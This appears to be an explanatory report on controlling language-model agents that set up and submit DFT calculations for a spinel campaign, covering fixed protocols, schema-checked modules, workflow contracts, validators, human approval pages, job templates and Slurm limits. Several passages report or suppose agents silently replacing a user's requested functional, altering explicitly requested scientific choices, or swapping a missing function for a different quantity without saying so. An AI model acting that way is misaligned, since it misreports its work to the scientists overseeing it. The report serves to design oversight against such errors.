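A standard protocol is a set of values that experts have tested on many materials and published under a name. De Miranda Nascimento and colleagues used their tests of grids and smearing to define three protocols. The errors below are averages for metals without lanthanides or actinides.

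| Protocol | Smearing (eV) | Maximum k-point spacing (Å⁻¹) | Average energy error (meV per atom) | Time relative to Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.374 | 0.30 | Not stated | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.272 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Stringent | 0.170 | 0.10 | 1.7 | About 10 |

AiiDA's workflows for Quantum ESPRESSO accept one of these names and fill in the corresponding parameters, so a planner could control the precision of a campaign by choosing one of the three. The planner may not need to make that choice, because the recommendations are simple enough for ordinary code to apply. Balanced suits insulators, since Stringent takes 1.82 times as long for them and improves little. Metals that contain lanthanides or actinides need Stringent. If nobody knows whether a material is a metal, the software can run Balanced first, inspect the electronic structure, and repeat the metallic cases with Stringent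 where the study needs the extra precision.

*Abinit 2025* (2025) notes that atomate2 users can also export a workflow as structured data and share it for others to verify. Any protocol's error figures are averages over the tested materials, so the error for an unusual compound can be larger.

The k-point spacing in the table already relies on the second method, a rule computed from the structure. A grid of 6 × 6 × 6 points may be adequate for one crystal and wasteful for another with a larger cell, so the protocol fixes the spacing between points and lets code work out their number. Along each direction the code needs

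N = |b| / λ, rounded up to a whole number,

where |b| is the length of the reciprocal lattice vector and λ is the maximum spacing. For a cubic cell with sides of length a, |b| = 2π/a. A spinel with a cubic cell 8.1 Å on each side has |b| ≈ 0.776 Å⁻¹. Dividing by 0.15 gives 5.2, so the Balanced protocol calls for a 6 × 6 × 6 grid. If the cell were twice as long in every direction, the same rule would give 3 × 3 × 3. The calculation takes no judgement, and a language model that did it by guesswork could only introduce errors.

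Where no protocol covers a class of materials, software can run a convergence test, repeating a calculation with progressively stricter settings until the energy changes by less than a chosen tolerance. The stopping rule needs care because two successive k-point grids can give similar energies by chance. De Miranda Nascimento and colleagues therefore required the energies, forces and stresses from the three densest grids to agree before they accepted a smearing value as a reference.

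Such tests take a lot of computing time. The experts who prepared the reference settings for TritonDFT's benchmark spent more than 500 CPU-hours on 68 crystals, or over seven hours each. At that rate, 3,000 spinels would take about 22,000 CPU-hours, and probably more, since most of the 68 have smaller cells. A campaign can reduce this time by testing a varied sample and applying the strictest settings found to all the materials. Using a language model to search for the settings doesn't necessarily save time. Taverniers and colleagues cite SimulCost, a study of 11 simulators in which tuning by language models could be slower than a conventional scan.

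### Settings chosen by the model in TritonDFT

TritonDFT uses the fourth method. Its planner splits a request into subproblems and assigns each to one of 13 permitted tools, most of them programs in the Quantum ESPRESSO package. Under the planner's prompt, this plan must not include any parameter values. For each subproblem, the model then receives a second prompt for the necessary settings, with instructions to avoid convergence tests and make an "educated estimate" that balances accuracy against computing time. After revising its estimate, the model writes the input file.

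The prompts describe a target but set no numerical limits, so the model has more freedom here than it would with a bounded field. The system also stores settings from successful calculations and shows them to the model when the next material is similar. The settings for one spinel can therefore depend on which other spinels the system has already simulated.

Hu and colleagues set three accuracy targets, 20, 10 and 1 meV per atom, and compared the model's settings for each with the cheapest expert settings that met it. The cost ratio comes from a formula and not from measured run times:

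cost ∝ E^(3/2) × N,

where E is the cut-off and N the number of k-points. Doubling the grid in all three directions multiplies N by eight, and raising the cut-off by half multiplies the first factor by 1.84. Together they increase the cost by a factor of 14.7, which is close to GPT 5.2's average excess at the loosest target.

At the intermediate target of 10 meV, which Hu and colleagues call the usual level for high-throughput work, GPT 5.2 passed 67.0% of cases using 8.95 times as much computation as the expert baseline. GPT-4o passed 38.2% using 1.28 times as much. A ratio below one does not indicate efficiency, since at 1 meV GPT-4o used half as much computation as the expert baseline but passed only 13.6% of cases.

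Band gaps from the full chain of calculations were less accurate. Among the runs that finished, the average error was 0.34 eV for GPT 5.2 and between 0.45 and 1.90 eV for the other models reported. Some of those gaps are also doubtful because the extraction step may record a gap of zero when a calculation uses smearing. In that case, Quantum ESPRESSO prints only the Fermi energy and not the highest filled and lowest empty levels. A spinel campaign would need a band-structure module that handles this case explicitly, or it could list some semiconductors as metals.

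Hu and colleagues did not run a standard protocol on the same 68 crystals. That comparison would take little work and would show most directly whether the model's judgement adds anything. Until someone does it, protocols and computed rules are the safer default for a campaign that ranks materials, because they give the same result every time and their errors are known for a broad set of structures.

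### A relaxation module, field by field

The list of declared fields can be short. *UniMatSim* (Xiang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs interatomic potentials through reusable modules, without a language model. In its sample configuration, the relaxation has three fields: a force threshold of 0.01, a limit of 500 steps and the name of the optimisation algorithm. The elastic module that follows relaxes the structure again with a threshold of 0.1. The difference may be intentional, but anyone who reads the file can see it and ask about it.

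A relaxation module for the 3,000 spinels needs more fields because it uses DFT. The design below is illustrative. "Fixed" values are the same in every run, "derived" values come from a rule in the module's code, and the model can set only the "open" ones.

| Field | Status | Value or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Open | An identifier from the approved list of spinels |
| Functional | Open, once per campaign | PBE or PBEsol |
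| Force threshold | Open, once per campaign | 0.02 to 0.05 eV/Å |
| Pseudopotentials | Derived | The tested set for the chosen functional |
| Energy cut-off | Derived | The highest value that any element in the campaign needs |
| k-point grid | Derived | Spacing of at most 0.15 Å⁻¹ |
| Spin polarisation | Derived | On if the structure contains an element from a list of magnetic ones |
| Hubbard U | Derived | Looked up by element in a tested table |
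| Smearing | Fixed | 0.272 eV |
| What may change | Fixed | Atomic positions and cell |
| Maximum number of steps | Fixed | 100 |

The node count and time limit are missing because the execution layer sets them. The functional applies to the whole campaign, so the model cannot relax one spinel with PBE and the next with PBEsol, two related functionals that give slightly different cell sizes. The force threshold has a lower limit because of the smearing. With the Balanced protocol, forces in metals have an average error of 0.021 eV/Å, so a much tighter threshold would add steps without making those structures more accurate.

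The spin polarisation rule deals with an omission common in the TritonDFT tests, but it doesn't settle every magnetic case. In many magnetic spinels, the moments on neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, so a calculation that starts with all of them parallel may converge to the wrong state. The module could flag such materials for expert review.

Suppose the user writes, "Relax all the spinels with HSE06." The request is reasonable because HSE06, a hybrid functional, usually gives better band gaps than PBE. If the model enters "HSE06" in the functional field, the schema check rejects the call before any input file exists. The error message lists the field, the rejected value and the two permitted options. The module must not switch to PBE by itself. The workflow of Taverniers and colleagues also never silently replaces a requested value with an acceptable one.

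The user can then accept PBEsol for the relaxation and ask for HSE06 in the band-structure module, if that module offers it. Otherwise the designers would have to extend the relaxation module, which means choosing suitable pseudopotentials, retesting the cut-off and grid, and allowing for far more computing time.

However, the schema check can miss a substitution. The model is given the permitted options, so it might enter "PBE" without reporting that the user asked for a different functional, and the call would still be valid. To catch this, a program can search the user's original message for the names of known functionals and stop if it finds one that differs from the selected option.

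When a request names no functional, a default cannot contradict it, so the module can apply one and record the field, the value and the reason. The code by Taverniers and colleagues does this for each default it supplies. Their log does not cover values that the model writes directly into the input file, because nothing in the file identifies their source. In the spinel module, the model never writes to the input file, and its three choices all appear as arguments of the call.

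## Writing a plan that software can check before anything runs

A module's fields limit what the model can do within one calculation, but the calculations in a campaign also have to fit together. A plan can be wrong even if every call in it is valid. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta et al., 2026) gives the example of a plan that loads a dataset, trains a predictive model on some of its columns, and uses that model to design new materials. A schema check on each call would not detect that the dataset lacked those columns, or that the design step needed a property the trained model doesn't predict. To catch such a mismatch in advance, software has to check the whole plan, so the plan must be in a form it can read.

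### Why software cannot enforce a plan in prose

Suppose the model writes: "I will run a static calculation for each relaxed spinel and then compute its density of states from the converged charge density." A chemist would probably approve this plan, but nothing ties it to the input files and job scripts that the model writes separately and the cluster runs. Vegh and colleagues point out that a model can write valid inputs for both calculations and still fail to link them through the saved density. A program can't find this fault by comparing the files with the sentence, because the sentence doesn't specify which file holds the density, which job writes it, or what condition it must meet before the next job starts.

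Another language model could make the comparison, but it could also be wrong. Singh and Vempati (2026) describe *HEPLocalAgent 1.0*, a system that prepares particle-collision simulations using language models small enough to run on a researcher's own computer. They kept every check in ordinary code because, if a model checked its own proposals, reliability would again depend on the least reliable component. They add that a larger model might pass many of the checks unaided, but that this would not make the checks open to inspection.

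A workflow contract expresses the plan as structured data, with named stages, files, dependencies and required checks. It controls what runs only if the execution layer accepts nothing else. Strickland and colleagues call a system "schema-gated" when it executes only validated requests. In their review of 20 software systems, only two combined free conversation with mandatory validation, and both validated single calls rather than whole plans. Language models assigned the scores used in that comparison, and the team has not yet tested its own design for whole plans.

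Deterministic code can write the contract instead of the model. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) presents a design in which the model only extracts the user's intent and code turns it into a workflow, so identical intents always produce identical workflows. This would suit calculating the band gaps of 3,000 spinels, since code can expand "band gap" into the same three stages every time. For a study that nobody has encoded in advance, the model has to draft the contract and software has to check it.

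### A contract for a static calculation and a density of states

The density of states counts the electron states available at each energy, so a band gap appears as a range of energies with no states in it. Computing a smooth curve requires many k-points. For large systems, VASP Wiki's *Fcc Si DOS* recommends first converging the charge density on a small number of k-points, then holding it fixed while computing the density of states on a finer grid. Reusing the charge density avoids repeating the self-consistency loop on the finer grid.

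VASP writes the charge density to a file named CHGCAR. The ICHARG setting determines which density the next run starts from, and a value of 11 makes VASP read the saved density and hold it fixed. A contract for one spinel could look like this.

| Contract field | Static calculation | Density of states |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | Finished relaxation of the same spinel | Converged static calculation of the same spinel |
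| Files consumed | Relaxed structure, pseudopotentials | Relaxed structure, pseudopotentials, CHGCAR from the static calculation |
| Files produced | CHGCAR | DOSCAR, which holds the density of states |
| Permitted action | One VASP run | One VASP run, only once CHGCAR exists |
| Checks on the inputs | The k-point grid covers the whole range of k | ICHARG is 11; functional, pseudopotentials and cut-off match the static calculation |
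| Checks on the outputs | The loop converged and CHGCAR is present | DOSCAR is present |

The rule about the static grid comes from VASP's documentation, which requires a density from a fully self-consistent calculation on such a grid.

Now suppose the model forgets the handoff. Without a contract, the result depends on what it happens to write in the second input file.

| Second input file | What VASP does | Result |
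|---|---|---|
| ICHARG is 11, but no step copies CHGCAR | Stops because it cannot read the file | A crash, perhaps after hours in the queue |
| ICHARG is 12 | Adds up the densities of separate atoms and holds the sum fixed | A finished run with a silent error |
| ICHARG is 2, the default for a fresh start | Starts from the same sum and repeats the self-consistency loop | Possibly a correct result, but wasted node-hours |

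The descriptions of 12 and 2 follow the VASP Wiki's *ICHARG*. The value 12 is valid and has legitimate uses, so a program that checks only the input file would accept it. To detect the error, the program also needs a record that the run was supposed to use the charge density from an earlier stage.

With the contract, a validator can find the missing handoff. It starts with a list of the files available at the outset, here the structure and the pseudopotentials. It then goes through the stages in order, checks that every file a stage consumes is on the list, and adds the files the stage produces. If the model left out the static calculation, the validator reaches the density-of-states stage with no CHGCAR on the list and rejects the plan. This check would miss the error if the model also failed to list CHGCAR among the files that stage consumes, so the validator needs its own rule that every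 density-of-states stage of this type consumes a charge density.

In the second pass, the validator compares the input files with the contract. It rejects any ICHARG other than 11 and any path that leads to another spinel's directory. These checks use no node-hours. CHGCAR doesn't exist yet, so the execution layer checks just before the second job starts that the static calculation converged and that the file is there.

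Some mismatches are harder to spot because both input files are valid. The LMAXMIX setting limits the detail with which VASP writes part of the density near each atom to CHGCAR. The VASP Wiki strongly recommends a value of 4 for runs that hold the density fixed in materials with d electrons, such as iron and cobalt spinels, and warns of large discrepancies on restart when a calculation uses a Hubbard U. If the static calculation used a lower value, CHGCAR would lack information that the next run needs. A contract can prevent this by requiring the earlier stage to use the setting that the later stage needs.

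### How LatticeMind builds and checks a project

LatticeMind, a system by Vegh and colleagues, applies this method with seven specialised agents. One of its test cases is a request for the spin-polarised density of states of iron, using the density saved from a preceding static calculation.

A researcher agent first searches the DFT code's documentation and the starting directory, which may contain structures, template inputs, pseudopotentials or earlier results. A supervisor agent then writes the contract. For the iron case, the contract lists both calculations, the density that links them and the checks each must pass. In RESCU, the link is an entry called rho.in, which must point to the output of the static calculation.

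Other agents generate the files. A parameterizer chooses the settings, including the functional and the k-points, and records its reasons. A structure builder prepares the atomic positions, and an adversarial review screens them if the structure is complex or has no source. An input builder writes the input files and the small scripts that later extract results. LatticeMind gives the model far more control over the settings than the relaxation module designed above, and relies on checks to catch errors.

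Those checks are the validators, which contain no language model. Vegh and colleagues compiled the rules from documentation, tutorial inputs and tested conventions.

| What the validators test | Example of a fault they can catch |
|---|---|
| Permitted fields, their aliases and value types | A keyword that RESCU doesn't have |
| Fields required for each type of calculation | A missing setting for a band structure |
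| Pseudopotential paths | A path to a file that doesn't exist |
| Stage dependencies in the contract | A density of states with no link to the static calculation |
| Band-structure paths | A line of k-points in the wrong format |
| Simple geometric constraints | A malformed cell |
| Output locations in a series of runs | Two runs that would overwrite each other's results |

When a check fails, LatticeMind sends the specific error back to the agent responsible for the file. The agent corrects the file, and the validators check the project again. Rechecking matters because, as Taverniers and colleagues observe, a model's correction can break parts of an input that already worked. In the tests, LatticeMind allowed at most three repair cycles. If the project still fails, the workflow stops without running the DFT code.

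A valid project then reaches the approval gates, where the user in an interactive session can approve the structures, the DFT runs and the later analysis separately. Approved runs go to the DFT code, and the generated analysis scripts run in a restricted environment that blocks network access and limits where they can write. Finally, a reporter agent assembles the results.

*MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that also has a contract for each step of its plan, but builds and verifies the simulation model one step at a time instead of checking the complete project in advance. It catches an error before later steps depend on it, and it verifies the physics as well as compliance with the solver's rules. This approach suits a single model that an engineer develops interactively. In a campaign of 9,000 jobs, checking all the links first exposes a fault in the third stage before 3,000 relaxations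 have run.

### The evidence from LatticeMind

The main benchmark has 44 cases for RESCU, including 19 total-energy calculations, 12 densities of states and 6 band structures. The rest cover magnetism, phonons and other properties. Vegh and colleagues ran each case once with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used the same standard for a pass as for the unassisted model, checking the files, the links between stages and the numerical result.

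All 132 runs passed, 119 of them with the first validated plan and 13 after one repair. The repairs all occurred in five difficult cases, such as magnetic nickel oxide and the phonons of silicon. The automatic clean-up did much of the correction without a model, raising the share of inputs that followed the code's rules from 37.9% to 84.1%.

The team then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components and measures the effect, to find out which parts of the system mattered. It compared eight variants using the same model and tasks, for a total of 552 runs. Two of the variants were the 69 runs of unassisted GPT-5.4-mini described earlier and the 69 with documentation.

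| Variant | Runs passed out of 69 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0% |
| Model with documentation | 1 | 1.4% |
| LatticeMind without validators, and therefore without repair | 40 | 58.0% |
| Repair only after failed DFT runs | 49 | 71.0% |
| LatticeMind without repair | 55 | 79.7% |
| LatticeMind without documentation | 58 | 84.1% |
| LatticeMind without the contract | 60 | 87.0% |
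| Full LatticeMind | 69 | 100% |

Vegh and colleagues report that adding components one at a time to the bare model raises the pass rate from 0% to 1.4% with documentation, 58.0% with the contract, 79.7% with validation and 100% with repair. When they instead remove one component at a time from the full system, they find that removing the validators causes the largest drop, to 58.0%, compared with 87.0% without the contract. Removing the validators also disables repair, which acts only on validator errors.

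With only eight variants, both readings must use the same 69 runs, so the 58.0% in both is not independent confirmation. The rise from 1.4% to 58.0% overstates the contract's effect, because the variant with the contract also has the specialised agents and their tools, while the bare model has to write everything in one attempt.

The variant that repairs runs after failure supports this interpretation. It also lacked a specification before execution, yet it passed 49 runs. It tried to repair 14 failed runs and corrected 5, so about 44 passed without repair, slightly more than the 40 that passed with a contract but no validators. The fall from 100% to 87.0% is a better measure of what the contract adds when everything else is in place.

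The gain from validation alone, from 58.0% to 79.7%, presumably came from the clean-up, which converts misnamed fields into the names RESCU accepts. Vegh and colleagues say validation in this variant only rejects faulty projects, and rejecting a project can't turn a failure into a pass.

Checking in advance was also cheaper. Language-model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. The full system used about 49,000 tokens per passing run, while repair after failure used about 102,000, plus the computing time for the failed DFT runs. Removing the contract raised token use per run by about 26% because the validators then had more errors to send back.

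Two further tests went beyond the RESCU benchmark. In the first, the team adapted LatticeMind to VASP by changing its documentation, rules and helper scripts. LatticeMind passed all 19 cases and built the density handoff in all 13 chains that needed one, which the unassisted model had never managed. In the second, LatticeMind regenerated the 23 input files for an expert-designed study of rhodium clusters on a semiconductor surface. This test checked the files and links but did not repeat the production calculations.

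### How far to trust these results

LatticeMind's results come from a preprint dated July 2026, and the test sets are small. Passing all 44 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of 92 to 100%, so the data are compatible with a failure rate as high as 8%. At that rate, 240 of the 3,000 spinel chains would be faulty if the system planned each one separately. Pooling the 132 runs doesn't remove the uncertainty, because all three models worked on the same 44 cases.

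The team also had an interest in the outcome. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Nanoacademic Technologies, which makes RESCU, and Vegh's conference poster, *An Agentic AI Framework for Automated DFT Workflows*, acknowledges the company's support for the project. The team wrote the validators, the cases and the scoring script itself. It drew both the validator rules and the test prompts partly from RESCU's documentation and tutorials, so the rules may fit these cases better than they would fit requests from people outside the team.

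As safeguards, the team fixed the prompts and scoring criteria before the runs, changed every case from its published example, and used no language model for scoring. The evaluation still lacks a test by outsiders with their own cases and a test with flagship models, which might make fewer errors for the validators to catch.

Singh and Vempati provide some independent support from particle physics. They compared three methods on 61 matched cases. When the model wrote the simulation commands directly, 2 cases passed. When it filled in a structured form and code wrote the commands, 8 passed. When code also checked the plan and restored values the user had stated explicitly, 52 passed.

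Structure by itself therefore achieved little. In a separate comparison of 47 cases, ordinary code made corrections in 36 and the model made none. However, the pass rates depend heavily on the scoring. The full system passed 43 of the 47 cases after the researchers adjusted for three differences in file conventions, but only 19 without the adjustment. These results point in the same direction as LatticeMind's, but they are weak evidence about DFT.

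### Valid plans that answer the wrong question

A plan that passes every check can still be useless. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) distinguishes structural validity, meaning that a workflow fits its schema, from scientific validity, meaning that the evidence adequately addresses the research question. Schemas can enforce only structural validity. Vegh and colleagues likewise leave physical validity to convergence tests, expert review, and an assessment of whether the method is adequate.

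In the paper's own VASP test, for example, the system computed a band gap of 0.8 eV for zinc oxide with the PBE functional and passed, because PBE is known to give about that value. The measured gap is roughly 3.4 eV. The test was fair, since it was meant to check whether the system could carry out a PBE calculation correctly. But a scientist looking for transparent semiconductors would discard zinc oxide based on that number.

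In the spinel campaign, suppose the scientist wants solar-cell materials with band gaps between 1.0 and 1.7 eV, and the contract specifies PBE for all three stages. The validators accept the plan because the files exist, the handoffs work and the settings match across materials. The execution layer then runs 9,000 jobs with PBE, which tends to underestimate band gaps, so the shortlist would include many spinels whose true gaps are too large and omit many that belong on it. Consistent settings let the scientist compare gaps between materials, but selecting materials by an absolute value also requires a method that predicts the gaps accurately.

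Changing the functional could introduce another error. HSE06 would usually give better band gaps, but the contract passes a fixed charge density to the band-structure job. Asiyeh asked about this combination on VASP's user forum (*HSE with ICHARG=11*), and a moderator replied that it is unsuitable because a hybrid functional depends on the electrons' orbitals as well as on the density. The band structure therefore needs a different procedure, but a validator that checks only for a CHGCAR handoff would approve the faulty plan. A rule can reject any hybrid functional combined with a fixed density, but validators can only test for mistakes that someone has foreseen.

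A plan may also omit part of the request. Singh and Vempati gave their system deliberately difficult requests, including contradictory, ambiguous and unsupported ones. In 57 of the 96 cases where the system should have stopped, a modified version of the request reached the approval stage. In 17 of those 57, the system had changed something scientific that the user had explicitly asked for. For example, it reduced a requested series of energies to a single run, or chose a default where the request was ambiguous.

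These requests were designed to cause trouble, so the rate is not evidence about ordinary use. But ordinary requests can fail in the same way. When the researchers asked for default plots, both models they tested left the plotting stage out of an otherwise valid plan. Similarly, a user might ask for spinel band gaps with and without 2% strain and receive a valid plan that covers only the unstrained crystals.

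### What a human approver should look at

When one contract covers the whole campaign, the approver can focus on the choices that all the jobs share. Validators trace file paths more reliably than a person does, so the approver can instead consider whether the plan fits the scientific purpose. For the spinels, an approval page could cover the following.

| What the page shows | What the approver should ask | A reason to reject the plan |
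|---|---|---|
| The user's original words beside the interpreted request | Has anything disappeared or changed? | The strained crystals are missing |
| The list of materials, with the number excluded and why | Is this the intended set? | The search left out inverse spinels |
| The functional and the property to report | Can this method answer the question? | PBE gaps will select solar-cell materials |
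| Every default, and every value the model chose | Would I have chosen this? | The model assumed that iron spinels are non-magnetic |
| Settings that differ between materials | Will the results remain comparable? | Some spinels have a different cut-off |
| Estimated node-hours and the limit | Is the answer worth the cost? | The estimate exceeds the allocation |

The fourth row requires the system to record where each value came from. HEPLocalAgent does this for important values by marking whether the user, the model or a default supplied them. Without these marks, the approver would have to compare a long list of settings with the original request to find the few that the user didn't ask for.

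The approver should also see some complete examples, chosen for difficulty rather than at random, because a general rule is most likely to fail on unusual materials. In this campaign, they might include a simple insulator, a magnetic spinel and the material with the largest cell. Reading three contracts and their input files takes little time, but it can't establish that the numerical settings are adequate, so dry runs and a pilot batch are still needed after approval.

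Little is known about how much a human approver helps in practice. Vegh and colleagues automated approval in their benchmarks, as did Singh and Vempati, so neither group measured it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a study of 248 people using a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants who took part in planning and execution could correct imperfect plans and execution errors, which improved the results. But they did not learn when to trust the agent by taking part, and plausible but wrong plans misled them. Taking part also demanded more mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions and made some plans worse.

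Experts reviewing DFT plans may do better than people booking flights, but a tidy contract with passed checks could give them false confidence. The approval page should therefore state what the validators did not test, such as whether the functional suits the question. If the approver changes anything, the validators must recheck the entire plan, because a new functional or an extra stage can invalidate links that were correct.

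Approval also has to cover the files that will run. HEPLocalAgent builds the simulation commands before it asks for approval and makes no planning calls to the model afterwards. If the model rewrote the input files after the scientist had approved the contract, the approval would no longer cover them.

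## Submitting jobs without giving the model the cluster

After a scientist approves a plan, a model that submits the jobs by typing commands on a login node can still depart from the plan, for example by requesting more nodes than the scientist approved. It is safer to put a small program between the model and the scheduler. The program takes a few values from the model's tool call, inserts them into a job script that a person wrote, and submits the script.

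Dawson and colleagues built LARA-HPC for the DFT code BigDFT. Its language models prepare the calculations, but all contact with the supercomputer goes through a Python package named remotemanager.

### A job script with three blanks

A remotemanager user writes a job-script template for each machine and marks the values that may change. Dawson and colleagues include an example for Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, Japan.

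| Part of the job script | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Fixed | "small" |
| Project that pays for the job | Fixed | One project code |
| Time limit | Fixed | 2 hours |
| Software environment | Fixed | The commands that load it |
| Number of nodes | Blank | From the tool call |
| Processes per node | Blank | From the tool call |
| Threads per process | Blank | From the tool call |

A process is a running copy of the program with its own memory, and many processes can split the work of one calculation. Each process can run several threads, which share its memory.

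Templates differ in how many settings the caller can change. Dawson's *Exploratory data science on supercomputers for quantum mechanical calculations* gives a Slurm template for Hokusai, another Japanese machine, in which the memory, queue, time limit and account are also blanks. Most of these have defaults, such as one hour for the time limit, but the caller can override them. This is convenient for a researcher, but a model filling in the same template could move a job to another queue or charge it to another project.

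pysqa, a Python package for submitting jobs, also uses templates. Users define them once and reuse them, because most people submit most of their jobs with very similar settings. The settings vary even less in a campaign of 9,000 nearly identical jobs.

Dawson and colleagues let a model use the Fugaku template by publishing a Python function as a tool through the Model Context Protocol. Their example function computes the energy of a water molecule and takes five arguments: the numbers of nodes, processes and threads, a switch for the dry run described below, and the spacing of the grid on which BigDFT represents the electrons. The code fixes the atomic positions and the functional, but the model still sets one simulation parameter, the grid spacing, which affects accuracy much as an energy cut-off does.

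When a call arrives, remotemanager writes the job script from the template, copies the input files and Python code to the cluster, and submits the script. It then monitors the job and retrieves the results and logs when the job ends. A user would otherwise do all this by hand. The process needs only the file-transfer and scheduler commands that every user already has, so a group can adopt remotemanager without asking the computing centre to install anything.

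The package also stores results. When Dawson repeats the same water calculation in a notebook, remotemanager returns the stored energy without submitting another job. In a campaign, a model that repeated a call by mistake would therefore not use node-hours on it again.

The model has no access to a shell, the scheduler or the cluster's files, so it can't delete a directory to free disk space. It also can't overload Slurm by checking the queue ten times a second, because remotemanager checks the queue.

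The model can still request too many nodes, because the example tool copies the requested number into the template with no upper limit. Unless the queue has its own maximum, the model could request 1,000 nodes for a three-atom molecule, and the two-hour limit would still allow that job to use 2,000 node-hours. A schema can prevent this by accepting only a limited range of values, such as 1 to 12. For the spinels, the tool could omit the argument and always use one node.

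### Testing a job without running it

A fixed node count must provide enough memory for the calculation. Otherwise, the job may wait for hours in the queue and then crash. LARA-HPC estimates the memory beforehand with a dry run, in which the simulation code reads the input and prepares the calculation but doesn't carry it out.

In BigDFT, a dry run replaces the usual program with a special version that reads the input files, loads the pseudopotentials, builds the grids and estimates how much memory each process would need. It skips the self-consistency loop, which takes most of the computing time, so it finishes quickly even for large systems. If something is wrong, it returns the same kind of error message as a real run.

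Dawson and colleagues demonstrate the memory estimate on a slab of titanium dioxide with a water molecule on its surface, 291 atoms in all. The user asked how strongly the molecule binds to the surface, which takes three calculations to answer. According to the dry run, a single process would need about 197 GB of memory for the slab with the molecule, about 195 GB for the bare slab and only 136 MB for the molecule alone.

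The user then gave the agent two facts about Fugaku. Each node can safely use about 26 GB, and the job would run four processes per node. The limit per process is therefore

26 × 1,024 MB ÷ 4 = 6,656 MB.

The agent made two more dry runs for the largest calculation.

| Nodes | Processes | Memory needed per process | Limit per process | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 6,935 MB | 6,656 MB | No |
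| 10 | 40 | 5,473 MB | 6,656 MB | Yes |

The first row shows why the dry run is better than simple division. Dividing 197 GB among 32 processes gives about 6,300 MB each, which would fit. The real requirement is higher, probably because each process keeps its own copy of some of the data. A model or a person who relied on division would have chosen eight nodes, and the job would have run out of memory.

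The agent recommended ten nodes, which leaves a margin of about 1.2 GB per process. It did not try nine, but interpolating between the two results gives about 6,100 MB per process, so nine would probably have worked too, with a smaller margin. A short loop in ordinary code could search more thoroughly by adding one node at a time until the dry run shows that the job fits. The loop must keep the grid spacing fixed, because a coarser grid needs less memory, and a model that was free to change the spacing could make the job fit on eight nodes but produce a less accurate result.

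Dry runs also catch some physical errors. While preparing reference calculations for an atomisation energy, LARA-HPC produced an input for a single hydrogen atom with a spin polarisation of 2, meaning two more electrons of one spin than of the other. This is impossible because hydrogen has only one electron. The input was valid Python and used BigDFT's functions correctly, so a check of the code alone would have passed it. The dry run rejected it with a message that gave the polarisation and the number of electrons, and the corrected version used a possible value.

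This worked because BigDFT's developers had programmed the code to compare the two numbers. If the model had instead left out spin polarisation, the input would probably have passed, and the energy of the hydrogen atom would have been wrong. A dry run computes no energies, so it cannot show whether the self-consistency loop will converge or whether the grid is fine enough. It also checks one job at a time, so it would not detect that two spinels have different functionals. The validators described earlier catch that mismatch by comparing files across jobs.

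One of the paper's examples shows how an error can survive a dry run. The user asked for the centre of mass of a water molecule, and the model called a function that BigDFT doesn't have. After the dry run reported the error, the model searched the documentation and used the centroid instead, and the code ran. Dawson and colleagues present this as a successful correction. But a centroid is normally the average of the atoms' positions, whereas the centre of mass gives more weight to heavier atoms. For the water geometry used elsewhere in the paper, the centroid would be about 0.50 Å from the oxygen nucleus and the centre of mass about 0.08 Å. Unless BigDFT uses "centroid" in an unusual sense, the corrected program returned the wrong answer without an error message.

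A later phase of LARA-HPC is meant to catch such mistakes by having a separate agent check whether the finished workflow matches the request, follows good practice and avoids wasting resources. Dawson and colleagues state that they have not yet implemented this phase end to end, so the user has to do the review. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on the hackathon where LARA-HPC was one of the projects, cites it as an example of why human validation remains essential on supercomputers.

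The evidence for LARA-HPC consists of use cases. Dawson and colleagues conclude that validation "significantly improves robustness", but they do not report how many workflows they attempted, how many passed, or how many would have failed without the dry run. The examples show that a dry run can find particular errors with little computation, which is useful, but not how often an approved workflow is correct.

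A group running the spinel campaign could use this method only if its DFT code has a comparable dry-run mode. The group could then do a dry run on the spinel with the largest cell and use the result to choose one node count for all the relaxations. It would still need a pilot batch of real jobs to find out how long they take, since BigDFT's estimate, at least, covers memory but not time.

### A node-hour budget for the spinels

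Suppose the dry runs show that every spinel fits on one node, and the template sets a time limit of two hours. The scheduler stops any job that exceeds its limit, so the most that the campaign can use is

number of jobs × nodes per job × time limit = 9,000 × 1 × 2 hours = 18,000 node-hours.

This limit holds no matter what the model writes, as long as the model cannot change any of the three numbers. Letting it change one of them raises the limit considerably.

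| What the model may do | Maximum use in node-hours |
|---|---|
| Choose only the material and the calculation | 18,000 |
| Also choose up to 10 nodes per job | 180,000 |
| Also choose a time limit of up to 24 hours, on one node | 216,000 |
| Also submit each job up to three times, on one node for two hours | 54,000 |

The model could reach the second figure through an ordinary mistake, such as reading that DFT calculations run faster on more nodes and requesting more nodes for all 9,000 jobs. Most of the extra nodes would do little to speed up calculations on small crystals, but the project would still pay for them.

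Every job in the last row of the table obeys the rules. Limits on nodes and time apply to each job separately, so they cannot stop a campaign that keeps submitting more jobs. The execution layer therefore also needs to keep a running total. Before it submits a job, it can subtract the most the job could use, here two node-hours, from the remaining budget. When the job ends, the layer adds back whatever the job did not use. If too little remains for the next job, it stops and asks the user.

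A group can usually set the budget well below the theoretical maximum. If a pilot batch shows that the average job takes 40 minutes, the campaign should need about 6,000 node-hours. A limit of 8,000 would leave room for slow jobs and reruns, and would stop a serious mistake long before it used 18,000.

### Limits that the scheduler enforces

A running total in the execution layer protects the allocation only if every job passes through that layer. The program that keeps the total may also have a bug. The scheduler can enforce the same limits separately, because every job goes through it, whatever its source.

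SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, part of the official Slurm documentation, lists settings that suit this purpose. Administrators can attach them to a quality of service (QOS), a named set of rules for jobs, and restrict the campaign's account to that QOS. The table uses SchedMD's names, in which TRES stands for trackable resources, such as nodes, processors and memory.

| Slurm setting | Value for the spinels | What it prevents |
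|---|---|---|
| MaxTRESPerJob | 1 node | A job that is too large |
| MaxWallDurationPerJob | 2 hours | A job that is too long |
| MaxSubmitJobsPerUser | 500 jobs | A loop that fills the queue |
| GrpTRESMins | 1,080,000 node-minutes | Total use above 18,000 node-hours |
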